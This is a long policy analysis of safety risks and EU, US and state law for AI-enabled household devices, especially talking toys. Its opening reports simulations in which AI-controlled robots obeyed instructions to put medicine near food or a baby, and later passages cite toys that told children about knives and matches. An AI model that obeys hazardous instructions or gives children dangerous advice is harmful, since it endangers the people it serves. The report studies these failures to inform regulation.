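Chang and colleagues' simulations included scenes in which the robot was instructed to put a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product beside food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The models did so in 61.1% of runs and refused in 6.7%, the worst result for any kind of hazard. In one case, Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the child. A force limit would not have prevented this, because the robot moved gently and did exactly what the instruction required.

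These products need to check whether an action is safe in its surroundings. A lock could require the owner's confirmation before obeying a remote command to open, and an oven could refuse to start remotely until someone presses a button on it. Alt suggests using a separate monitor to compare each robot action with known hazards, and requiring operators to acknowledge the specific danger before overriding a refusal. These checks can also fail: a monitor that does not recognise the medicine bottle will let the robot put it down. They also make the product less convenient, so a maker competing on price and ease of use may leave them out.

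### One fault in many homes

A fault on a shared server can affect every connected device on the same night, which engineers call correlated failure. Worn parts usually break in one home at a time. If a million devices each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, about 1,000 will fail in almost every year, at scattered times. If they all depend on one server with the same yearly chance of a fault that makes every device fail, the long-run average is still 1,000 failures a year, but all million devices fail together in about one year in a thousand and none fail in the other years.

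A clean safety record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a shared server than for a million separate motors. Ten years without a serious fault would be strong evidence that the motors are reliable, but a server with a one-in-fifty chance of a serious fault each year would still be quite likely to go ten years without one.

In these security cases, a single flaw affected several products from the same company. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers as its vacuums, and the flaw also affected some of the power stations. One update flaw affected seven Ecovacs models and product series. A fault at a shared supplier such as Xiaozhi AI, which has 1.5 million connected devices, could similarly affect several brands.

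Very small risks per device add up at that scale. Suppose a platform of 1.5 million devices controlled small heaters, and a faulty update injured one user in 10,000. That would cause 150 injuries, spread across so many brands and towns that each company might see one or two and treat them as bad luck. Only the platform, or an authority collecting reports from all the brands, would be likely to notice the pattern.

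A shared server also makes repairs faster. DJI could fix thousands of vacuums without asking owners to do anything. A company can reduce the risk of a bad update by sending it to a small share of devices first. If the platform in the example started with 1% of its devices, or 15,000, there would be about a 78% chance of at least one injury in that group. The company could then stop the update and prevent nearly all the other injuries, if somebody reported the first one and the company waited long enough to hear about it. A gradual release gives no protection against an intruder who can command every device at once, or against a model provider that changes its model for all customers on the same day.

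## European Union law and the duties that reach a cheap AI device

A talking bear on sale in the European Union has to comply with at least five laws, which cover toys, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, radio equipment and general product safety. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models include the 10^25 FLOP presumption, but its other duties depend on what an AI system does and who uses it, so they can apply to a bear with a very small model. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and there are respectable legal arguments for and against putting a bear's chatbot in that category.

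### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

Under Article 6(1), the AI in a product is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third-party assessment of the product before sale. Annex I includes the laws on toys, radio equipment, lifts and medical devices. It does not include the Cyber Resilience Act or the General Product Safety Regulation, so a third-party assessment under either of those laws does not make the AI high-risk.

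*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised both conditions in July 2026. It kept the older definition of a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The new wording defines only "safety function", which a component fulfils if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A part with no safety purpose can therefore still be a safety component if its failure is dangerous.

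The regulation also added three paragraphs to Article 6. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment that covers only risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference, does not satisfy the assessment condition.

The exclusion for convenience features changes less than it seems to. AI that picks a toy's bedtime music is outside the category, but it would have been outside the old definition too. A convenience feature that can fail dangerously is still covered under the next paragraph of the law. The exclusion also does not mention play or entertainment, which is what most toys are for.

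### What high-risk status would require

The company that sells a high-risk AI system under its own name, which for a toy is usually the brand, must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The company must also keep detailed documentation, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure.

Article 9 is the most useful of these rules for a talking toy. It requires companies to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, and to test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The maker of a talking bear would have to state a failure rate it considers acceptable. If it chose one dangerous conversation in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 test conversations with no dangerous ones to support that figure. Toy law has no comparable rule for what a toy says.

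High-risk status would also help the brand get information about a model it rents. The brand and the model's supplier would have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the brand needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A brand that downloads an open model may struggle to find anyone to sign the agreement.

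After sale, the company must monitor the system and report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. An unplanned change of model would count as one if it affected the bear's compliance. This rule is much clearer than the general EU guidance on products that change after sale.

### What toy law leaves to the AI Act

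*Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), the Toy Safety Regulation, applies from 1 August 2030 and replaces a directive from 2009. It covers products for play by children under 14, even if they have other uses. Under its general safety requirement, a toy must not endanger anyone's safety or health when a child uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Toys must also meet particular safety requirements on physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity.

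None of the particular requirements is about AI. According to recital 14, toys containing AI must comply with the AI Act, so the toy law should not set particular requirements for AI hazards. (Recitals help people interpret a law but create no duties.) Under recital 13, the general requirement still applies to hazards that no particular requirement covers. A toy bear that teaches a four-year-old to strike a match could therefore break toy law, but that law does not specify how a laboratory should test for this.

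Article 25 requires the manufacturer to carry out a safety assessment before sale, analysing the toy's hazards and how far children may be exposed to them. The article lists hazards from chemicals to radioactivity, but the words "in particular" show that the list is not complete. For a toy that falls under the AI Act, the manufacturer must also take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. Recital 16 adds that the assessment should consider any risk a connected toy poses to mental health, but Article 25 does not mention mental health.

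The duty to consider children's vulnerabilities refers only to using the toy "as intended". Most makers don't intend for a child to ask a toy bear about knives, but they can easily foresee it. The general safety requirement covers foreseeable use, so a careful maker would assess such questions too. The maker must also update the assessment when relevant information appears, which would presumably include a consumer group's published test results.

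The toy must stay safe throughout its foreseeable period of use, so the manufacturer remains responsible if a new AI model makes the toy dangerous six months after sale. Another company can take on the manufacturer's duties if it makes an unplanned change that affects safety and then supplies the altered toy. A provider that updates a model on its own servers does not supply toys, so responsibility under toy law probably stays with the brand.

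Article 26 determines who checks the toy. The manufacturer uses self-assessment if it has applied harmonised standards that cover "all relevant safety requirements" identified in its safety assessment. If no such standards exist, or the manufacturer has applied only part of them, the toy must undergo EU-type examination, in which a notified body examines the toy's design and certifies it. The notified body must review the certificate at least every five years, or sooner if necessary, such as when a component changes.

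Toy law leaves AI hazards to the AI Act, but the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only if toy law requires an outside assessment.

### Is a bear's chatbot high-risk?

Those who would classify the chatbot as high-risk rely on the definition of a safety component, which includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The definition does not require the AI to touch anyone or control a motor. Kumma's answers about knives and matches show how a chatbot's failure could lead to an injury.

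Toy makers can reply that conversation has no safety purpose and that the chatbot's failure is harmless, because a bear that loses its internet connection becomes an ordinary soft toy. They can also argue that any injury depends on a child acting on what the bear said. According to recital 7 of the 2026 regulation, AI does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

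The reply is convincing for a lost connection but much less so for a dangerous answer. A machine that starts at the wrong moment has malfunctioned, even though it would be safe with the power off. A chatbot sold for small children has likewise malfunctioned if it explains how to light a match. It is harder to argue that a psychologically harmful answer is a malfunction, because there is so little evidence about which answers damage a child's health.

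If a second AI model checks the bear's replies and blocks dangerous ones, that filter could count as a safety component even if the chatbot does not. Its purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety, which is how the 2026 regulation defines a safety function. The Act's definition of intended purpose also covers promotional material, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that advertises "built-in guardrails to keep your child safe" would therefore struggle to deny that the guardrails have a safety purpose.

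Perversely, a bear with an AI filter could then be high-risk while a bear without one is not. Applying the words about failure to both bears would avoid this, as would treating the chatbot and its filter as one system. The European Commission's draft guidelines seem to favour the second approach. Gowling WLG, another law firm, says that connected AI systems may count as a single system for classification under the draft.

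The role condition also covers AI that is itself a toy. A plush bear fits this description poorly, because it is still a toy when the AI is off. A plastic gadget that only converses fits better, and if it qualifies, nobody would need to show that its AI is a safety component. But recital 15 of the toy regulation mentions only safety components, so legislators may not have considered this possibility.

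Whether a talking toy needs EU-type examination depends on a small difference in wording between Article 26 and recital 69. No harmonised standard covers what a toy says to a child. If conversation creates a risk that the maker should have identified in its safety assessment, then standards do not cover "all relevant safety requirements", and Article 26 requires EU-type examination. Toy makers can point to recital 69, which says self-assessment is adequate if standards cover "all the particular safety requirements". Standards already exist for those requirements, which include chemicals and flammability, so the maker could assess a talking toy without EU-type examination.

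On this condition, the case for outside examination is stronger. A court may use the recital to interpret Article 26 but not to override it, because only the article has legal force. Article 26 also refers to the maker's own safety assessment, which has to go beyond the listed hazards. It would be odd to require a maker to identify a danger and then ignore that danger when deciding who should check the toy. A maker therefore has a better chance of avoiding high-risk status by contesting the role condition.

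The text modestly favours classifying a bear that converses freely as high-risk, at least where its answers could lead to physical injury. Many makers will probably decide otherwise, since nobody has to approve their classification before the bear goes on sale.

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 June (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026). The draft therefore predates the July amendment. According to William Fry, a law firm, it covers toys and does not adopt the broad reading of the high-risk category that some had pressed for, which may help toy makers. But according to a legal summary on Mondaq, it also gives "safety component" a meaning specific to the AI Act, independent of the phrase's meaning in other product laws. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026)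 states that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### High-risk toys that the maker checks alone

A toy can be high-risk and still undergo only self-assessment. For example, a toy bear might use AI to watch for battery overheating and cut the power, which is clearly a safety function. If harmonised standards cover every hazard in the maker's safety assessment and the maker has followed them all, toy law lets the maker assess the bear without an outside body. Under Recital 15, using this option should not change the bear's classification as high-risk.

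Article 43(3) of the AI Act lets the maker use self-assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission can write common specifications when suitable standards are missing.

The 2026 regulation added a sentence that seems to conflict with the condition before it. Under the new sentence, manufacturers need not choose outside assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system", unless the product's own law requires it. The two provisions are consistent if a lack of AI standards forces a maker to use a notified body but high-risk status alone does not. If the new sentence also removed the need for AI standards, the earlier condition would have no effect. The standards are late, which is one reason legislators gave for postponing the high-risk rules. If they are still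 missing in 2028 and the Commission has not written common specifications, makers of high-risk toys will need a notified body.

Once the standards exist, the same company could choose the AI model for its bear, decide what failure rate is acceptable, run the tests and sign the declaration. High-risk status would require the company to do this work and keep records for the authorities, but would not guarantee that anyone outside the company examined the bear before sale.

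Notified bodies under toy law can also assess the AI requirements, provided that authorities have already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Act requires notified bodies to have staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. Laboratories that test toys for loose parts and flammability may not have such staff.

### A bear, a vacuum and an app

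The same rules give very different results for three common products:

| | Talking bear | Robot vacuum for the home | Children's chatbot app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety law | Toy law | Radio equipment law | General product safety law, if it applies to apps |
| High-risk under Article 6(1)? | Unsettled | Very probably not | No |
| Safety check before sale | Maker or notified body, depending on standards | Maker | Maker, if the law applies |
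| Cyber Resilience Act | Important product; outside check unless the maker follows recognised standards | Ordinary product; self-assessment | Ordinary product; self-assessment |
| AI Act transparency duty | Yes | Only if it converses | Yes |

The vacuum may well contain a safety component. If a vision model stops it at the top of a staircase, a failure of that model could let a machine weighing several kilograms fall on someone below. The vacuum meets the role condition but not the assessment condition, because radio equipment law always lets manufacturers assess health and safety themselves. That law can require an outside check of how a device uses radio frequencies or protects personal data, but under the 2026 amendment such a check does not count towards the assessment condition. Most home cameras and voice-controlled lamps fall outside the high-risk category for the same reason, however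 dangerous a particular failure might be.

A chatbot app fails the role condition because no law in Annex I covers it. The current toy directive excludes interactive leisure software such as computer games. A brand could therefore offer the same model, with the same instructions and dangerous answers, in a toy bear that might be high-risk and in an app that is not.

Either the bear or the app could also become high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses, including emotion recognition. This means inferring a person's emotions from biometric data such as facial images. A toy that judges a child's mood from their tone of voice would probably qualify, but one that only reacts to the words "I'm sad" would not. A company can argue that its system poses no significant risk if it documents the reasons and the system does not profile people. A bear that builds a record of one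 child's moods and preferences would have trouble meeting the last condition.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products and downloadable software. Manufacturers must protect them against unauthorised access, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act also covers a manufacturer's own servers if the product needs them for one of its functions, so it would probably have applied to the flaw in DJI's vacuum servers. Connected toys that speak, film or track a child's location are classed as "important products", which need an outside security assessment unless the manufacturer has followed recognised standards or obtained a suitable European security certificate.

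A talking bear may therefore need an outside security check even if its maker assesses everything else. The assessor would look at who can read the child's conversations or take control of the toy, but not at how the bear answers a question about matches.

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under radio or low-voltage law, so it does not apply to an ordinary robot vacuum. Nobody has settled whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance, so the regulation might apply to it.

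Robots that do count as machinery fall under the Machinery Regulation, which the 2026 regulation moved from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Companies whose products fall under a Section A law must follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly, but for Section B products nearly all of those rules must come through the sector's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. Whether the protection ends up much the same depends on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

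### Bans and transparency duties

The AI Act's bans apply to every AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. One bans companies from selling AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, if its aim or effect is to distort their behaviour significantly and this is likely to cause significant harm. This ban could cover toys that urge a child to keep playing. If a toy pleads with a four-year-old not to leave, age and influence would be fairly easy to establish, but significant harm would be much harder because no study has measured it. The ban might apply more clearly to a toy that pushed children to reveal family secrets or spend large sums.

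Another ban covers AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A toy that infers children's moods from their voices could therefore be lawful at home but unlawful in a classroom. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI that makes intimate images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the company intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions. That ban concerns depictions of people, so it would not normally cover a toy bear that discusses sexual subjects with a child.

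Companies must also design conversational AI so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Few adults would mistake a plush bear for a person, but a three-year-old might not be sure what is talking. Under the Act's recitals, companies should consider users' age when a system is meant for vulnerable groups. A line in the parents' leaflet seems inadequate for small children, so a toy might have to explain what it is in simple words. That could interrupt pretend play, but one short explanation at the start would be less disruptive than repeated reminders.

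The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated audio in a way that software can detect. This requirement probably applies to a talking toy's voice. The mark may help someone identify a recording as AI-generated later, but it doesn't help the child who is listening to the toy.

### Dates and protection in the meantime

The rules take effect over more than five years:

| Date | What starts to apply |
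|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | General Product Safety Regulation |
| 2 February 2025 | First AI Act bans |
| 1 August 2025 | Security and privacy rules for connected radio equipment |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act transparency duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including emotion recognition |
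| 11 December 2027 | Main Cyber Resilience Act requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk products |
| 1 August 2030 | Toy Safety Regulation |

For two years from August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply alongside the 2009 toy directive. The directive also has a general safety requirement and a choice between self-assessment and outside examination, so the dispute over the bear will arise before 2030.

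A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk product before 2 August 2028 may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A bear that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the shelves for years. The 2026 regulation does not specify whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change, but it probably does, since the model determines nearly everything the bear says. If so, a brand might keep an old model to avoid the new duties, even if a newer one is safer. Brands that rent their models may not have that option, because the provider can retire a model at any time.

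Until August 2028, what a toy says to a child falls mainly under the directive's general safety requirement. Market surveillance authorities can use it against a dangerous toy without waiting for an AI standard, and the new regulation keeps this power. According to Recital 80, some toys met every particular requirement and still put children at risk. But an authority has to find the toy and show that the toy's answers endanger children.

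The General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps that more specific laws leave. When judging whether a product is safe, companies and authorities must consider its cybersecurity and, where relevant, its ability to learn and change. For toys, the regulation mainly adds rules on online sales, accident reports, recalls and remedies. It matters more for devices that have no detailed law of their own. Its application to a children's chatbot app is less certain, because it was written mainly for physical goods.

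EU law protects buyers' data better than it protects their children from what an AI toy might say. Connected radio equipment sold since August 2025 must have safeguards for personal data, and since September 2026 makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. A company that left thousands of transcripts open to strangers would have difficulty defending itself under these rules. If a toy bear explains how to light a match, however, its maker can still dispute whether any specific requirement applies.

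### Reducing duties that overlap

The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where manufacturers of high-risk products can do less under the AI Act because product law already covers the same requirements. It can reduce almost any of the main high-risk duties, including risk management, testing and documentation, but only if the product law gives equal or better protection on the point in question and the overall level of protection does not fall. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the decision.

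Industry has understandable objections to double regulation. A toy maker already has to analyse hazards, keep a technical file and control production. Repeating much of this work in another format costs money and may not make the toy safer, and two authorities might interpret similar duties differently. Most toy manufacturers are small or medium-sized, as the European Union's toy regulation acknowledges, and small companies have fewer staff to handle the extra work. Legislators accepted much of this argument when they moved machinery to Section B.

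Critics reply that the two sets of rules cover different dangers. Older product laws barely cover unpredictable answers, bias or a model that stops following its instructions. Recital 37 of the 2026 regulation supports the critics, describing the AI Act's requirements as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". The Act had also long allowed companies to combine the two sets of tests and paperwork, so a maker could save time and still meet every duty.

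The critics have the better argument about talking toys. The Commission may reduce a duty only where toy law offers equivalent protection, and toy law deliberately leaves AI hazards to the AI Act. Toy law's general safety requirement doesn't make anyone set a maximum failure rate for conversations or test the toy against it, though a toy maker could argue that the requirement is equivalent because it covers every risk to a child's health. The Commission could reasonably let a maker keep one technical file instead of two, but if it removed the duty to test what the toy says, toy law would have no equivalent duty to replace it.

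## Law in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, almost every toy for children aged 12 and under must pass tests at an independent laboratory before it goes on sale, while many European makers may assess their own toys. But the laboratory checks only the physical toy, and the federal product safety agency does not treat a toy's conversation as part of its job. California and New York have responded by banning many AI toys for several years. Britain relies on a general duty to sell safe toys. China regulates the AI service separately from the toy, but mainly for users inside China.

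### What an American toy laboratory examines

Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, the manufacturer or importer sends samples of a children's product to a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted. If the samples pass, the company issues a certificate of compliance. The main rules for toys are in ASTM F963, a standard that the private body ASTM International publishes and Congress made mandatory. It covers small parts, sharp edges, magnets, batteries, flammability, toxic substances and loudness, but not the content of a toy's speech.

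The company must repeat the tests regularly, normally once a year, and after any material change, meaning one that could affect whether the toy meets the rules. A new battery might count as a material change. No rule covers the toy's replies, so the maker can normally replace the language model that determines them without retesting the toy.

In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a February speech to toy makers, Feldman called the agency "not a content regulator". The agency treats only physical injuries directly caused by a product's "physical characteristics or operation" as hazards.

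The requirement of a direct cause is the most debatable part of this position. A talking bear arguably operates by talking, so a burn that follows its advice on striking matches could result from its operation. Under the CPSC's regulations, a product can also be defective because of its instructions or warnings. Those provisions concern instructions for using the product itself, and matches are a different product, so the agency could defend its narrower reading, though the law does not clearly require it.

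Feldman added that the agency had found no evidence of AI in toys causing real injuries. This is some reassurance about batteries and motors but much weaker evidence about conversation, because a hospital record of a child burned by a match would probably not mention a toy bear that had talked to the child about matches.

Three senators asked the CPSC to act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), the agency replied on 13 February 2026 and is taking no steps to apply its powers to AI in toys. Feldman wants industry to write standards instead, through the committee responsible for ASTM F963. Updates to that standard become mandatory, so the committee could in principle add a binding test of whether a toy explains how to light matches.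 A test for emotional dependence would be harder to add, since the CPSC says such harm is outside its authority.

Robot vacuums and home cameras get less scrutiny than toys because they are not children's products. Federal law does not require independent safety tests for most of them, although many retailers ask for a private certificate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires tests of their radio signals, but not of whether a vacuum stops at the top of a staircase.

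### Children's data and advertising claims

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services aimed at children under 13, including those behind connected toys. A company must explain what data it collects and normally get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. It must also keep the data secure and delete it when no longer needed. Amended rules, with a main compliance date of April 2026, require a written security programme and separate consent for many disclosures to other companies.

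The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces COPPA. In September 2025 it accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of cheap programmable toy robots, of violating the law by letting another company collect children's locations through the robots' app without parental consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because Apitor could not pay.

COPPA does not require a company to have an outsider test its toy, and it has no rules on what a toy may tell a child. A company may join a private certification scheme approved by the FTC, and following the scheme's rules counts as complying with COPPA. kidSAFE runs one of these schemes. Miko had cited its kidSAFE certification before Senate staff found its robot's replies open to download.

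The FTC can also act against deceptive advertising, which may be its best tool against a talking toy. In a March 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) lists claims that toys provide academic tutoring, build confidence or act as "a safe, gentle friend", and argues that these claims are largely unsubstantiated and could therefore count as unfair and deceptive. Under American advertising law, a company needs a reasonable basis for such claims before it makes them. The FTC could ask a maker for its evidence without proving that the toy had harmed anyone. However, a maker could avoid this problem by promising less, without making the toy any safer.

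In December 2025, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to toy makers to ask whether independent testers had checked their products for harmful or manipulative conversations (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). They also asked for the results and for details of any review of psychological risks. The senators had to ask because federal law doesn't require companies to run such tests or publish the results.

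Several proposals are before Congress. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a separate federal bill on AI toys.

### A security label without an administrator

The US Cyber Trust Mark was meant to help shoppers identify secure devices. The FCC created this voluntary label in 2024 for wireless consumer products, which would include talking toys, cameras and vacuums. An accredited laboratory would test the product, and a code beside the mark would link to details such as how long the maker will provide security updates. Companies on the FCC's list of national security risks, which now includes DJI, cannot use the mark.

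The FCC chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead the scheme, but later began investigating the company's ties to China. UL withdrew in December 2025, before the label became common in shops.

Even if the label worked, companies that expect their products to fail would have no reason to apply, and a parent could not tell whether an unlabelled toy was insecure or its maker had chosen not to pay the fee. The label also covers only security.

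### The texts of the two state bans

*SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) reproduces the final text of California's ban on toys that include a companion chatbot. Nobody may make, sell or exchange such a toy, or hold one for sale. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

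New York's ban, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any "AI companion" that is part of a children's toy. The term comes from an earlier state law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). That law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions and preferences, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

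| | California SB 867 | New York S.9408-A |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | From 22 February 2027, for five years |
| Age group | Under 16 | 12 and under |
| AI covered | Human-like chatbots that can meet social needs | Companions with all three listed features |
| Who can sue | People whom a violation has injured | The attorney general |
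| Amount | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

New York joins its three features with "and", so the ban covers only products that have all three, which narrows it considerably. A robot that always forgot earlier conversations, as Miko 3 did in its usual mode, would probably be legal. A maker could probably also avoid the ban by removing unprompted questions about feelings. Either toy might still tell a four-year-old where to find knives, because doing so requires neither memory of earlier conversations nor questions about feelings.

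The law's text doesn't fit well with the public case for it. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, she warned parents about toys "saying harmful things" and using explicit language. The text targets attachment and does not ban dangerous answers. Removing memory and emotional questions might well reduce attachment, so the law could still do some good.

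California's definition is harder to avoid. A maker could argue that a bear with no memory cannot sustain a relationship over many interactions. But that ability follows the word "including" in the law, so a court might treat it as one example of meeting a child's social needs and not as a separate requirement. A child can also use the same bear for company every night, even if it has no memory.

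The two laws also differ in how they treat shops. The California Retailers Association wanted only retailers that knowingly sold a banned toy to be liable, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). The final text has no such limit. This is hard on shops whose stock changes after delivery, as when a software update gives a simple talking bear a memory. But a rule that excuses ignorance would give retailers a reason not to check what they sell.

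New York bans anyone from selling the toys, but the law's enforcement clause lets the attorney general sue only an "operator", meaning a company that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. The brand clearly fits this definition, but an ordinary toy shop might argue that it provides only the toy and another company provides the companion. Hughes describes the law as applying to online and physical retailers, which is true of the ban but may not be true of the penalties.

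A company's liability could exceed its revenue from a cheap product. A brand that sold 1,000 bears in California at $99 each would take in $99,000. If every buyer could show an injury and each sale counted as a violation, it would owe at least $1 million. The injury requirement could sharply reduce that sum, because a parent whose child was unharmed would have to argue that paying for an illegal toy was itself an injury. In New York, the attorney general need not show that anyone was hurt, and a single violation lasting 30 days could cost the company $450,000.

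### Apps, adult robots and imported toys

Neither ban covers an ordinary chatbot app. California's law applies only to physical products, and New York's only to children's toys. A company could replace a talking bear with a silent one and offer it alongside a children's app that uses the same character and AI model. The bear and the app would probably count as a single toy if the app recognised the bear or spoke through it, but probably not if a parent merely put the phone next to the bear.

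Apps do face other rules. California requires companies to give users they know to be minors a reminder, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Companies must also take measures against some sexual content. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that New York's October 2026 law makes companies block harmful features for users under 18, including a chatbot pretending to be a friend. A child in New York may therefore be able to use a restricted chatbot on a tablet but not a similar one in a new toy bear.

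General household robots are outside both bans unless they count as toys for children. A robot that folds laundry and chats with a ten-year-old could be legal if its maker designed and marketed it for adults. Many Amazon listings gave an age range of 16 to 18 for toys promoted to small children, but that label would not settle whether the bans apply. California's law covers toys "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16, so the promotion could be enough. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that an earlier version relied on what the manufacturer designed or intended. New York uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which also takes account of advertising and how consumers see the product.

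The main difficulty with imports is enforcement. A company in Shenzhen that sells a banned toy bear to a family in Los Angeles has probably broken California law, but the family would have to sue a seller that may have no American office. New York's attorney general would face much the same difficulty. Parents may legally buy and own the toys, and neither law orders companies to switch off the ones children already have.

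Both laws also miss a toy that becomes a companion after it is sold. Suppose a brand sells a bear that only plays recorded songs and then adds a chatbot through an update. The update is hardly a new sale, and sending software to a finished toy is not obviously manufacturing. New York could have covered this by banning companies from operating an AI companion in a toy, but its law bans only making, exchanging, distributing and selling such toys.

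### For and against a pause

Steve Padilla, the sponsor of California's bill, argued that safety rules for these toys are "in their infancy" and need time to catch up. The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the Assembly committee that young children are especially likely to become emotionally dependent on a machine that imitates empathy. It said that children learn social skills from adults, other children and imaginative play, and should not be a "testing ground" for AI companions.

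A ban on AI chatbot toys is easier to impose before most families own one. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's moratorium, said that "we still have time to act" in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026). Once a child has loved a talking bear for two years, taking away its voice could cause the distress that legislators hoped to prevent.

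Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) sets out the main objections to such a ban. It argues that a ban treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as one with none. Companies would have no reason to compete on safety, because no safety improvement would make their toys legal. The foundation would prefer that California identify specific hazards and set standards for them, as it does for other toys.

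This objection has some force, but companies can still compete on safety in the other 48 states, and a maker that hopes to return to California in 2031 has a reason to build a good safety record. A standard for particular hazards would be better where somebody can write one. Testers could already check, for example, whether a toy explains how to strike a match. But nobody yet knows what pass mark to set for attachment, so a standard would not cover that risk for now.

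Reason also complained that an age limit of 18 would cover tutoring tools and learning platforms. Legislators partly addressed this by lowering the age to 16 and limiting the law to physical products, but an educational robot with a friendly personality might still be illegal. The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, warned that an unclear definition of "toy" would lead to lawsuits, and the final wording has not removed that risk.

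The foundation's stronger argument is that the ban merely postpones the problem. SB 867 does not order anyone to write a standard or study children. New York's first draft, a bill also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have required four state officials to report within four years on educational value, attachment, parental controls, security and pressure to buy subscriptions. The version that legislators passed includes no study or task force.

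Both laws may also hinder research. In a trial of AI toys, somebody has to make the toys and give them to families, and neither law exempts researchers. A university in New York that gave 400 talking bears to parents could be distributing banned toys. The state could then have as little evidence in 2032 as it has now. Legislators could easily have included an exemption for supervised trials.

The Toy Association, the American toy industry's trade body, opposes moratoriums and supports a study of children's safety, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). The association said in *AI in Toys* (2026) that it was working with member companies on voluntary guidelines, and in a statement on connected toys that toys sold in the United States must meet more than 100 safety standards and tests.

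Those tests address fears about loose eyes and toxic paint well, but the association describes their purpose as physical safety. Voluntary guidelines could improve the products of careful companies, but would do less about an unknown brand that sells a $29 bear through an online marketplace and belongs to no trade body. The association's call for a study is sensible, and would be compatible with a pause if somebody paid for the study.

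Pennsylvania legislators held a hearing on a three-year moratorium on sales of AI-enabled toys, according to Altoona Mirror's *Panel weighs 3-year pause on sales of AI-enabled toys* (2026). Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that consumer advocates are urging more states to impose bans. A Maryland bill would have regulated the toys rather than banned them and required a panel to report on them every year, but it died, according to Pluribus News.

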